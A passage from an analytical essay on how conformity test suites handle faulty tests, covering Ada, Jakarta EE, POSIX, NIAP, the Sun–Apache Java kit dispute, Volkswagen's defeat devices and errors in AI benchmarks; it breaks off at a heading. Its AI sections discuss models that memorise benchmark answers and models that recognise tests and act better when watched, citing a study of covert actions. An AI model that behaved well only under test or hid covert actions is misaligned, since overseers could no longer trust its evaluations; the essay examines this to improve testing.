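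Still, Brukardt's main point holds for any product that a customer can test at home and that behaves the same way each time. If the suite, its expected results and the grading rules are all public, the customer doesn't have to trust the laboratory. An outsider can also find a faulty test and show what is wrong with it, which is very hard with a secret suite.

Self-testing has its own drawbacks. A customer has to know enough about the compiler to set up the suite, and enough about Ada to tell a compiler bug from a bad test. If the customer and the maker disagree about what the language requires, someone still has to rule, because running the suite again won't settle the question. Self-testing also removes a strong reason for makers to report faulty tests, because they don't risk losing a certificate. A maker that tests its own compiler can just note that the test is wrong, which leaves the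 fault in the suite for the next user.

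## How other testing programmes settle disputes over tests

A programme can rely on self-testing and still give makers a reason to report faulty tests. Jakarta EE products are server software that follows a family of standards for Java. Their makers run the official tests themselves, but they need approval before the official website lists a product as compatible, so a faulty test can keep a product that meets the standards off the list.

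### A challenge under Jakarta EE

The Eclipse Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, runs Jakarta EE, a set of standards that each have their own project team and a test suite called a *Technology Compatibility Kit*. Under Jakarta EE's rules, the standard takes precedence over the kit wherever the two differ. A maker that finds a difference files a petition (Jakarta EE's term is "challenge") with the project team. The petition must cite the relevant section of the standard, identify the test and explain the correct behaviour.

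The maker can challenge a test on four grounds: the test conflicts with the standard, it demands more than the standard does, nobody could reasonably implement the requirement as written, or the test works only with a particular product. The maker can't use a challenge to argue that a requirement is useless or that a rival is lying about having passed. Certification is an honour system, so the maker has to take up a complaint about lying with the rival.

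Complaints that the kit is too lenient go through a separate process for suggesting improvements, and new tests have to wait for a major or minor release. Only makers can file challenges, so the British objection to the Ada draft, that outsiders had no way to contest the suite, would apply here too.

In July 2024 the team behind WildFly, a Jakarta EE server, was about to release version 33. In *SE 21 Faces 4.0 TCK challenge*, Stansberry (2024) wrote that only three tests were preventing the server from being certified on Java 21. The tests were for Faces, the standard for building web interfaces. He asked for permission to skip them on Java 21 and offered to keep running them on Java 11 and 17.

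The Faces project's lead accepted the challenge and let WildFly exclude the tests. The tests were failing because of formatting differences between Java versions, unrelated to what they were meant to check. The request was narrow, so the tests could still detect real faults on the older versions.

A maker that loses a challenge can appeal. If it claims that the project broke the rules for handling challenges, the Jakarta EE Specification Committee reviews the procedure but not the technical merits. Technical objections go through a separate appeal route.

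### When nobody answers

Jakarta EE projects should ideally settle a challenge within two weeks, because a delay can keep a product off the market. But many of these projects depend on a few busy people, and some challenges get no reply. The Ada panel took about two weeks on average to settle a challenge.

In 2025 the Jakarta EE Specification Committee's *Spec. Leads, Please take action* asked every project to choose between two procedures for handling challenges to its tests. Under *active resolution*, a challenge succeeds only if someone on the project approves it. Under *lazy consensus*, it succeeds automatically if nobody responds within a set period, which the committee thought should be two to four weeks. Projects that didn't choose would get lazy consensus with a two-week limit. A maker relying on a challenge that was accepted automatically would have to cite it when applying for certification.

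Lazy consensus protects makers when an adjudicator doesn't respond, but it can also let a bad challenge remove a good test because nobody read the challenge. The committee's sample rules reduce this risk by letting any project member stop the countdown and ask for a proper review. That works only if somebody is paying attention, which is least likely in the projects that most need a deadline.

The committee has had trouble carrying out its plan. In March 2026 its minutes recorded that challenges to the Security and Authorization kits had gone unanswered for more than two weeks. In April someone suggested imposing lazy consensus on every project. The Eclipse Foundation posted *Jakarta EE TCK Process 1.4.2* (2026) later that month, but the July minutes still reported no progress on automatic acceptance.

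When a project goes a long time without reaching agreement, the rules recommend excluding the test and dealing with the question in a later version of the standard. This gives the maker the benefit of the doubt, as in the Ada programme.

### Repair or removal

An accepted challenge leads to an updated kit without the faulty test. Removing the test is quick, but nobody then checks the requirement. In *Could one of the committers please add the `challenge` label to persistence/issues/388*, Scott asked the project responsible for Persistence, the standard for storing data, whether to repair two challenged tests in the existing kits or exclude them. A proposed fix was available.

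The rules favour excluding a challenged test over repairing it, since a release that updates the list of excluded tests may not add or change any others. One reason is that a repaired test could fail a product that had already passed, a problem the Jakarta EE Specification Committee discussed in 2022. One proposal was to let makers run an alternative test in place of the challenged one, which would keep some check on the requirement without forcing every maker to switch at once.

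Makers don't have to use the newest release of a kit, so an existing certification stays valid after an exclusion. The drawback is that two products certified for the same standard may have passed slightly different sets of tests.

### UNIX and three kinds of fault

The Open Group, an industry consortium, certifies operating systems whose vendors want to use the UNIX name. It also runs a programme with the engineering body IEEE for POSIX, a related standard for operating systems. When a product fails a test, the fault can lie in the standard, the test or the product, and The Open Group has a separate remedy for each.

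If the standard is unclear, the programme may issue an *interpretation*. If the test is wrong, the programme records a *test suite deficiency*, which it usually fixes in a later release. If the product is wrong but the fault is minor, the programme may grant a *temporary waiver*, which lets the maker register the product despite the failure.

An applicant first checks the published lists of earlier rulings. According to an older Open Group guide, the organisation updates its lists of interpretations and deficiencies at least every three months. If the lists don't cover the failure, the applicant files a problem report. The POSIX reporting system gives separate roles to those who maintain the tests, those who write the standard and those who run the certification programme.

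The first entry in The Open Group's *Problem Reporting and Interpretations System* concerns a test of a function that sets the speed of a terminal connection. The test caused trouble on computers with a certain type of chip. The Open Group ruled that the test suite was deficient, so the failure didn't count against the product. Makers had already met this problem under the previous generation of standards, and the suite's release notes listed it as a known fault, but there is little urgency to repair a test once makers can cite a ruling.

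Under The Open Group's rules, an interpretation can make a product conform when people had thought it didn't, but never the reverse. Any later applicant may cite the interpretation, regardless of who requested it.

This spares makers the kind of reversal that Alsys suffered with its Ada compiler, but it puts buyers at a disadvantage. If a passage has a strict and a loose reading, and some certified products follow the loose one, an interpretation can't impose the strict one. The standard's authors would have to revise the text.

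### Rulings that amend a security profile

The National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP) runs the US scheme for Common Criteria certificates. For each type of product it publishes a *protection profile*, a document containing the security requirements and the checks a laboratory must carry out. Questions about a profile go to a Technical Rapid Response Team. NIAP publishes rulings as *Technical Decisions*, which apply to later evaluations.

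The revision history of NIAP's *Protection Profile for Application Software* (2025) indicates roughly how long rulings stay separate from the main text. Version 1.2, from April 2016, included several clarifications prompted by questions to the response team. Version 1.3 incorporated the available Technical Decisions in March 2019, and version 1.4 did the same in October 2021. Version 2.0 followed in June 2025. Between versions, laboratories therefore had to read the profile together with a growing number of decisions, sometimes for more than three years.

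NIAP can also settle a dispute by changing the requirement, because it owns both the requirements and the checks, whereas the Ada Authority could change only the tests. This makes a badly written rule easier to fix, but it gives less protection to a maker that built its product to the published text, because NIAP can change that text if it turns out to be inconvenient.

### Web tests with no certificate

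Browser makers share large public test suites that don't lead to a certificate. Test262 checks implementations of the programming language JavaScript, and web-platform-tests covers browser features such as page layout. Anyone can propose a change to a test on the code-hosting site GitHub, where other contributors review it in public.

A maker that disagrees with a test can add it to its own list of expected failures without getting the test changed or removed. For example, the 2015 JavaScript standard requires *proper tail calls*, which let a function finish by calling another function without using extra memory. Test262 has tests for this feature, and Apple supports it in Safari. The makers of Chrome and Firefox chose not to support it, but the tests stayed in the suite.

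If certification required passing every test, someone would have had to withdraw those tests, waive them or refuse to certify two of the world's main browsers. Without certificates, the suite can publicly record the disagreement, but nothing forces the browser makers to resolve it.

The table compares three of these arrangements with the Ada procedure.

| | Ada | Jakarta EE | The Open Group | Web suites |
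|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may file | Anyone, on technical issues | Makers | Users of the reporting system, typically applicants | Anyone |
| Valid grounds | Any technical issue with a test | Four listed grounds | Unclear standard, faulty test or minor product fault | Any fault or gap in a test |
| Who decides | The Authority | Project lead or a triage team | The Open Group | Reviewers |
| Time limit | "Timely" | Ideally two weeks | Lists updated at least quarterly, under an older guide | None |
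| Remedy | Withdraw or modify the test | Exclude the test | Interpretation, deficiency ruling or temporary waiver | Change or remove the test |
| Publication | Lists of withdrawn and modified tests | Issue tracker and updated kit | Searchable database | Public discussion and code |
| Existing certificates | Modified tests apply to assessments after a set date | Stay valid | An interpretation can't make a conforming product fail | There are none |

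### Withdraw the test or waive it for one maker

The choice between withdrawing a test and granting a waiver should depend on whether the test or the product is at fault. Withdrawing the test helps every maker, while a waiver helps only the maker that receives it.

If the test is wrong, a waiver solves the problem only for the maker that receives it. The Ada programme did something similar when it excused only Honeywell from the faulty test C64103A. Another maker with the same problem would have had to notice the fault and argue the case again.

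If the product is wrong, withdrawing the test hides the fault. Other makers can then stop meeting the requirement too, and buyers can no longer rely on any certified product to meet it. A waiver limits the damage to one product because the test still applies to all the others.

Waivers are still unfair to competitors. Suppose two makers find the same minor fault shortly before testing. One delays its release to fix the fault, while the other gets a waiver and reaches the market first. An expiry date on the waiver reduces this advantage because the second maker must still fix the fault eventually. Publishing the waiver also helps because buyers can see that the two certificates aren't quite equivalent.

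The POSIX programme added this kind of waiver to its policy through a problem report. According to The Open Group's *Problem Report 0031 Details*, a maker can get the waiver only if its product has a limited number of errors and it shows that they are minor, with "negligible impact on interoperability or portability". The certification authority then decides "at its sole discretion" whether to grant it.

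This much discretion is risky because the programme charges fees and has a reason to keep its applicants happy, and because "minor" is a matter of judgement. A sensible safeguard would be to let competitors comment before the authority renews a waiver, since a temporary waiver could otherwise last for years.

Makers often prefer to challenge a test rather than fix their product. On an Apache Software Foundation wiki, Mark Thomas, a developer of the Tomcat web server, wrote that he wasn't interested in trying to pass a test that Tomcat failed. If he couldn't ignore the failure, his first choice was to challenge the test, because the standard allowed a server to override the setting in question and Tomcat always did. He may well have been right about the standard, but he also wondered when anyone had last asked whether Tomcat passed the test kit. If buyers don't ask, a maker has little reason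 to fix its product or to get a bad test removed.

### Sun, Apache and access to the Java kit

A maker can use all these procedures only if it can get the tests. In 2006 the Apache Software Foundation, a charity that develops free software, was building Harmony, its own version of the Java platform. Sun Microsystems, which had led the writing of the Java standard, owned the official test suite, the Java Compatibility Kit, and also had its own Java product.

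Harmony had to pass the kit before it could claim to be compatible. Passing also brought legal protection. As the Apache Software Foundation's *FAQ* explains, companies that helped write the standard had to license any patents an implementer couldn't avoid using, but only to products that passed.

Sun offered Apache the kit for free, but with a condition that restricted where people could use the tested software. Someone could run Harmony on a desktop computer, for example, but couldn't freely run it on the same computer inside a shopping-centre kiosk or an airport X-ray machine. Apache couldn't accept this because its licence allows any use.

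Magnusson's *Open Letter to Sun Microsystems* (2007) followed months of private talks and gave Sun 30 days to offer an acceptable licence for its Java test kit or explain its refusal. Magnusson argued that Sun was breaking the contract governing the Java standards process. It barred the company leading a standard from imposing conditions that limited anyone's right to create or distribute an independent implementation. He also accused Sun of using the kit to protect part of its commercial Java business. Apache had signed more than 15 other licences for Java test kits, none of which had such a restriction.

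Sun said little in public to defend the condition. In *Sun's Initial Response to the Open Letter by Apache* (2007), the company said Java had many stakeholders and it couldn't please them all. It pointed to its plans for an open-source version of Java, which it said would include test kits. Simon Phipps, who handled open source for Sun, called the matter very complex in *A Response from Sun* (2007) and declined to debate it through "one-sided open letters". In RedMonk's *Apache's Open Letter to Sun* (2007), an analyst who had spoken privately to both sides thought they agreed on the basic facts.

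A better argument for Sun is that test suites cost money to write and maintain, and a certified free product could take away the sales that pay for them. Apache replied that a company could avoid paying for the kit only by shipping Harmony's tested version unchanged, and would still need a licence for the Java brand. This limits the threat to Sun's income, but some customers might have been happy with the unchanged version.

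Sun could also argue that an owner needs control over the kit to stop incompatible versions from spreading. That justifies requiring every product to pass, but not the restriction on use, because putting a computer in a kiosk doesn't make its software any less compatible.

After buying Sun, Oracle kept the restriction. It said it licensed test kits on "fair, reasonable, and non-discriminatory terms" that met its obligations, according to Silicon UK's *Oracle Asks Apache To Continue With JCP And Java 7*. But it announced at a meeting in Bonn that Apache would not get the kit without the restriction, according to the Apache Software Foundation's *Statement by the ASF Board on recent Java-related events*.

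Apache had taken the dispute to the Java process's Executive Committee, on which it had a seat. The committee could vote on new versions of Java but had no real power to make Oracle change the licence. It approved the plans for Java 7 and Java 8 by 12 votes to 3. eWeek's *JCP Gives Java 7, 8 Roadmaps Greenlight Under Protest* reports that Apache, Google and an individual member, Tim Peierls, voted against the plans because of the dispute.

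The Apache Software Foundation resigned from the committee in December 2010. Apache said in *The ASF Resigns From the JCP Executive Committee* that most members, including Oracle, had publicly opposed such restrictions and then approved a version of Java that came with them. Oracle had wanted Apache to stay and had re-nominated it the month before, according to ADTmag. *The ASF's Position on Oracle's TCK License* records that Apache's access to the test kits Oracle had provided for other Apache projects later expired.

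Apache never reached the point of disputing a test. A fair procedure for challenging expected results would not have helped, because Sun and then Oracle could exclude a competitor before testing began. The Ada standard guards against such exclusion with its rules on access to the suite and on who may run the Authority.

Oracle later handed the server part of Java to the Eclipse Foundation, where it became Jakarta EE. Each test kit now comes in an open-source version that anyone can run and a signed version for official compatibility claims. This largely solves the problem of access, but competitors still judge each other's challenges. The Specification Committee, which hears procedural appeals, includes people from IBM, Oracle, Fujitsu and Payara, all of which have their own Jakarta EE servers. The rules on challenges don't require a project lead or committee member to step aside when a rival's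 certification is at stake.

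## Public tests, withheld tests and products built to pass them

Anyone can now read and run the Jakarta EE test kits, including the makers whose products have to pass them. A maker can therefore adjust its product until it passes without improving anything a customer would notice. Keeping the tests secret makes this much harder, but a wrong expected result can then stay in the suite for years because hardly anyone outside the team that wrote the tests sees them.

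How much a maker can gain from reading the tests depends on the product. The Ada programme publishes its whole test suite, probably with little harm, while published emissions tests helped Volkswagen cheat for years.

### Why the Ada tests are public

ISO/IEC limit the price of the Ada suite to the cost of copying and shipping, and recommend that no exclusive or intellectual property rights affect its use. The draft doesn't explain the price limit, but self-testing, public review and the right to dispute a test all depend on people being able to afford the suite.

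When a test suite is public, a maker can concentrate on the faults it would reveal. For a compiler this is mostly harmless, because a repair made to pass a test usually benefits every customer. The code that handles an empty slice in a test also handles empty slices in customers' programs. But a maker in a hurry has no reason to work on rules that no test covers, so those rules are neglected.

A dishonest maker could go further and build a compiler that recognises a test by its name or text and prints the expected result. With the tests public, this would be easy to do for the two or three tests that a compiler kept failing. It would also be easy to expose, because anyone can rename the variables in a public test, reorder a few lines and run it again. If the compiler passes the original but fails the copy, the maker would have to explain the difference, and its officer may have signed a false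 declaration.

### Volkswagen's diesel software

Car owners can't check their own exhaust in the same way, so they depend on the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Every vehicle sold in the country needs an EPA certificate of conformity, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. In the standard test, a car runs on rollers in a laboratory and follows a published *drive cycle*, a fixed sequence of speeds.

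According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, Volkswagen engineers started designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter US limits on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases. They realised that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would want to buy, so they wrote software that recognised the published drive cycles used in testing. The car met the limits during a test, but on the road the software cut back the emission controls and the car emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States.

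By 2012 some cars had developed hardware failures, and the engineers suspected that running in test mode was straining the exhaust system. In 2014 they changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched only when it detected a test. They also made the software check the angle of the steering wheel, presumably because drivers don't steer during a test on rollers. Volkswagen told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

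The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, had meanwhile heard that some European diesels passed their tests but polluted much more on the road. It hired West Virginia University to measure three diesel cars on American roads with portable equipment. Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016), who did the work, put the award at about $69,000. The results come from ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S*:

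| Car | Nitrogen oxides on the road, compared with the US limit | Standard laboratory test |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen with a nitrogen oxide trap | 15 to 35 times the limit | Under the limit (0.022 g/km) |
| Volkswagen with urea injection | 5 to 20 times | Under the limit (0.016 g/km) |
| BMW with urea injection | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not done |

A fault could not easily explain the two Volkswagens' high emissions on the road, because a broken car would have polluted in the laboratory too. Their emission controls evidently worked, but only on the rollers. The BMW's results suggested that a diesel could also meet the limit in ordinary driving, although one car is not much evidence and its emissions were high on hills.

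The university published its study in March 2014. Regulators then questioned Volkswagen for more than 18 months, while its employees blamed innocent technical problems. According to the US Congressional Research Service, carmakers ran their own checks on cars already in use, and the EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year. Detecting the cheating took a test that the software didn't recognise. More tests of the usual kind wouldn't have helped much, because the cars would have passed those as well.

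In September 2015 the EPA formally accused Volkswagen of breaking the law. A week later, the agency warned all carmakers that it might test any vehicle under other driving conditions that "may reasonably be expected" in normal use (EPA, 2015). It also began testing every 2015 and 2016 diesel car model for similar software. By 2 November it had accused Volkswagen of installing defeat devices in its larger diesel engines too, allowing emissions of up to nine times the limit.

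US law already covered more than the published test. Muncrief, German and Schultz (2016) quote the US definition of a *defeat device*, which is a control that makes the emission system less effective in conditions that drivers can reasonably expect to meet, with some exceptions. The EPA therefore varied the test without changing the requirement. A maker that had built its car to pass the published test would have had a good case for calling this unfair if the requirement had covered only the published drive cycle.

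High emissions on the road don't prove that a car recognises tests. ICCT later reviewed European diesels built before road testing began there in 2017. Government authorities had run 1,400 tests under controlled conditions, and 77% to 85% of the results, depending on which generation of emission rules the car followed, were above a level that ICCT called "suspicious". ICCT took this as a sign that the cars probably had illegal defeat devices. That may be right, but ICCT chose the level itself, and an exhaust reading can't show why the software reduced the controls. Regulators learned the reason in Volkswagen's case only after long questioning.

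### Values generated afresh for each session

One way to keep a test public without giving away the answers is to generate new inputs every time. NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program* describes how this works for encryption and similar algorithms:

1. The tester tells NIST's server what the product supports, such as the message lengths it can process.
2. The server generates inputs to match.
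3. The product processes the inputs, and the tester sends back the outputs.
4. The server checks the outputs and returns a verdict.

Almost everything except the new inputs is public. NIST publishes the program that generates the inputs and checks the outputs, according to its *Automated Cryptographic Validation Test System Generators and Validators*. Celi (2025) writes in *ML-DSA and SLH-DSA External Interface Test Vectors* that NIST also generally provides ready-made sample inputs for every algorithm it approves. Makers can practise on a free server. Only accredited laboratories may use the server that leads to a certificate, and under NIST's *Accessing the ACVTS*, they must first complete a full validation on the practice server.

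Users can therefore find mistakes in tests that didn't exist the day before. NIST's *Issues* lists a complaint from March 2023 that the expected result of a decryption test didn't match a user's calculation. The complaint alone doesn't establish who was wrong. NIST (2025) corrected a generator that could produce inputs of an unsupported length for a digital signature algorithm, updating the practice server on 14 January 2025 and the official one on 31 January. Finding such errors matters more in a test generator than in a fixed suite, because a faulty generator can keep producing bad tests.

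This design has two limits. NIST never receives the product, so it has to rely on the laboratory to stop a dishonest maker from calculating the answers with a different program. Fresh inputs also don't stop a product from recognising that it is being tested. If regulators had invented a new drive cycle for every Volkswagen but kept the cars on rollers, the software could still have detected the test because the steering wheel wasn't turning.

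The method also needs a program that can calculate the right answer for any input. No such program exists for most Ada rules, or for judging whether an AI model's medical advice is acceptable.

### Published methods, withheld items

When people have to write the tests by hand, the owner can publish the method and withhold the individual questions or test programs. Makers would get the requirements, the grading rules, a description of how the owner writes them, and some worked examples. They would know what their product has to do, but not which cases the laboratory will try.

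If a product runs on its maker's computers, as many AI models do, the laboratory reveals every withheld question to the maker by asking it. The laboratory then has to run the product on its own machines, get an enforceable promise that the maker won't keep the questions, or retire each question after one test.

Secrecy also lets the owner change an expected result after seeing which products failed. To rule this out, the owner can publish a *cryptographic hash* of the items and expected results before testing begins. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. When the owner releases the file, anyone can recalculate the code and check that the file has not changed.

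Releasing *retired items* also helps outsiders estimate how many of the withheld ones are faulty. Suppose an owner has 1,000 items, retires 100 at random and publishes them with their expected results. If outsiders find three faulty ones, the best estimate of the fault rate among the 900 still in use is also 3%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.6% to 8.5%, or 6 to 77 faulty items. Even six would be enough to fail a perfect product under an all-pass rule.

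The estimate works only if the owner picks the retired items at random and outsiders check them carefully. An owner that retires its best items first will look more accurate than it is. Retirement also comes too late to help a maker whose product was wrongly failed. TeleSoft got its answer in two weeks, but if items are released annually, a maker might wait a year just to read the one its product failed.

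### Confidential review of a disputed item

A maker that needs an answer sooner could ask for an outside expert to examine the withheld item. The laboratory would give the maker its product's output, the clause the product supposedly broke and as much of the reason as possible. If the maker filed a petition, the owner would show the item to an expert with no stake in the maker, its rivals or the test.

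The expert should work out the answer from the standard before seeing the expected result, because it is too easy to find an official answer plausible. If the two differ, the test's owner has to point to the text in the standard that supports the expected result. If it can't, it withdraws the item and recalculates the verdict for every product the item affected, including those whose makers never complained. The owner can publish the clause and the expert's reasons without publishing the item.

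The maker still has to argue about something it hasn't read. The Ada panel's disputes with Westinghouse and Alsys suggest that excluding the maker from the discussion is a serious handicap even when the experts are good. The expert should therefore be able to ask the maker questions. The maker could also choose its own specialist, bound to secrecy, to read the item and argue the case.

If that still isn't enough, the owner can show the maker the item and then retire it. This should be a last resort, because a maker could dispute every failure to collect the items. At ten disputes per product, a set of 300 items would run out after 30 products. The owner could limit the losses by showing an item only when the expert finds the case doubtful.

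For some AI tests even this would be out of the question, because the items themselves contain dangerous information.

### AI models that have seen the answers

A compiler maker can only cheat on a test deliberately, but an AI developer can train a model on the answers by accident, because the training data includes huge amounts of text from the internet. If a published test and its answers are in that text, the model may memorise some of them, and audits of coding benchmarks have found signs of this. A declaration like the one in the Ada standard wouldn't cover this, because it applies only to intentional deviations. The developer would have to state how it searched its training data for the test and what it found.

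The effect on a score can be large. Suppose a model can solve 60% of questions of a certain kind, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the published ones, regardless of how hard they are. Its expected score is:

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.72

The published test would then put the model at 72% when its real ability is 60%.

A laboratory can detect this by writing 600 questions, publishing a random half and withholding the rest. The model above would score about 72% on the published half and 60% on the withheld half. Chance would typically produce a gap of about 4 percentage points, so a gap of 12 is strong evidence that something is wrong. With only 50 questions in each half, chance would typically produce a gap of about 9 points, so the laboratory couldn't be confident that a gap of 12 indicated a problem. The comparison also stops working once the withheld half leaks.

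### AI models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise a test, even if it has never seen the questions. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*. Tests often contain clues, such as an invented company or an unusually easy chance to misbehave. Volkswagen's engineers had to write code to recognise a test, whereas a model can learn to do so in training without its developer planning it.

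In September 2025 Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported that they had tried to train two models not to take *covert actions*, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information. Across a range of tests, the rate of these actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the researchers found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they believe they are being tested, and they couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. The figures are for older models and don't show the rates for current ones.

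A simple calculation shows how badly this can distort a verdict. Let f be the model's failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test, and r the share of test cases that it recognises. If it always behaves well in the cases it recognises, the laboratory will record a failure rate of:

(1 − r) × f

If a model fails 5% of the time in real use and never mistakes real use for a test, it should have less than a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure. If it recognises 90% of the trials as tests and never fails those, its recorded failure rate drops to 0.5% and it has a 22% chance of passing. If it recognises 98%, the chance is 74%.

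Withholding the items doesn't solve this problem, because the model reacts to what a test looks like. A laboratory also can't rely on counting how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning, since a model may behave differently without writing down why.

Testing a model on real requests from ordinary users, with their permission and with private details removed, is the closest equivalent to Volkswagen's road test. Real requests give the model fewer clues that it is being tested than invented scenarios do. They are much better for finding common failures, such as bad medical advice, than rare ones. A model may get a real opportunity to sabotage its developer's work only once in millions of requests, so a laboratory testing for sabotage still has to invent a convincing opportunity.

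## Wrong expected results in AI benchmarks and who corrected them

Most published comparisons of AI models rely on *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with a method for marking the answers. A model can score too high if it has memorised the answers, or too low if the benchmark marks correct answers as wrong. In 2026, auditors found the second problem on a large scale in three well-known benchmarks.

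### How a benchmark produces a score

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, each task comes from an open-source project in which someone reported a problem and a programmer fixed it. The model gets the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to write its own fix. A program then runs *hidden tests* on the model's code. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the problem is fixed. Others pass both before and after the fix, and check that it hasn't broken anything else. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes, and its score is the share of tasks it gets credit for.

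FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, uses an *answer key* instead. The model submits a short program that outputs its answer, and a script compares that answer with the stored one. According to *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), the answers are large numbers or complicated mathematical objects, so a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. All three worked for Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the benchmark.

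In both cases the grader is a program. The score also depends on the *harness*, the software that gives the model its task, runs its tools and controls how much of its earlier work remains available to it.

A benchmark like SWE-bench resembles a conformity suite, but benchmarks usually aren't based on a published standard. When TeleSoft thought an Ada test was wrong, it could cite the language manual. A developer who disputes a SWE-bench task can cite only the task description, and programmers wrote the hidden tests to check one particular fix. Disputes over mathematics benchmarks are easier to settle, because a well-written problem determines its answer and a competent reader can derive it.

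Benchmarks also rarely have a pass mark, so a wrong test doesn't keep anyone's product off the market, but it lowers the score of every model that answers correctly. There is normally no adjudicator, so the benchmark's owner decides whether to correct a mistake, and others can choose whether to keep quoting the scores.

### SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove bad tasks from the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems, three engineers to each, and OpenAI kept 500. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to limits in the models or flaws in the benchmark.

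It took the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious faults:

| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details of the code that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% |
| The tests check features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
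| Other faults | 5.1% |

One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of a program. The hidden tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name the original programmer happened to use but the task description never mentions. A model that writes the same function under another name fails before the tests check whether its code works.

In another task, the original programmer had fixed three separate problems in a mathematical function at once. The task description covers one of them, but the tests check all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

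The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which were ones that o3 had trouble with. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. o3 could solve those, so their tests are less likely to reject correct answers, but some may accept wrong ones.

OpenAI also found that its GPT-5.2 model had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's written reasoning included details from the project's later release notes, so the model had probably seen them in training. Leading models from Anthropic and Google could also reproduce parts of the original fixes.

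OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same. It suggested a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but didn't publish a corrected set of tasks or recalculate old scores.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI released SWE-bench Pro as a harder successor, with 731 public tasks in several programming languages. The best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, estimating that about 30% of the public tasks were broken.

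OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a different method from the first audit. An automatic filter checked every task's instructions, tests and model attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as doubtful. OpenAI then had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and searched the surrounding code, and then a researcher made the final decision. In the other, five engineers judged each task, forming an opinion before they saw the filter's analysis.

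The agents and their supervisor counted 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%, while the engineers counted 249, or 34.1%. The 30% figure is a rough compromise between the two.

Without a standard, some disagreement is to be expected. A vague description is acceptable only if a good programmer could work out the rest from nearby code, and competent people can disagree about what a good programmer would work out. The Ada programme would have sent such a question to a committee. OpenAI instead settled it by hiring more reviewers and reporting both counts.

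This audit also looked for tests that are too easy. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. Both figures may be too low, because the filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a task that every model passes produces few such records.

The technology news site The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis removed the benchmark from its index of coding agents in mid-June, before OpenAI gave up on it. OpenAI again published no corrected scores, and this time it recommended no replacement.

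### FrontierMath

Epoch AI knew from the start that some of its FrontierMath answers were wrong. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about 1 problem in 20. Epoch's staff then collected errors as they found them. According to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), by October 2025 they knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of problems but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious.

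The real figure was much higher. A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch believed most of the flags were right, but had people check them before it released new scores. On 12 June it published a second version, with these changes listed in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*:

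| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

Epoch had therefore found errors in 147 of the 350 problems, or 42%. Some of the gap between 5% and 42% may come from a broader definition of an error, but the 2024 reviewers probably also missed many errors, because a problem that takes a specialist days to solve takes almost as long to check properly.

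The mistakes may have distorted an earlier conclusion about AI. In the October 2025 article, Epoch pooled the results of many models and found that at least one of them had solved 57% of the problems. It guessed that even endless repetition would leave the total below 70%. If a third of the problems had fatal errors, a model that always reasoned correctly might have stopped at about 67%. Much of what looked like a limit on the models could have been a limit of the answer key. (A fatal error doesn't always make the stored answer unreachable, so this is only a possibility.)

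Epoch kept the first version available, so anyone can see what changed. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that scores had risen across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch also published new scores for what it called a selection of notable models, in a post reproduced in backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old scores for other models can't be compared directly with the new ones.

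A very high score is some evidence that an answer key is now sound, because a model that reasons correctly will match a wrong answer in the key only by accident. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had scored 98% on Tier 4. This would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had never had access to any of the answers.

### Graders for answers that no script can check

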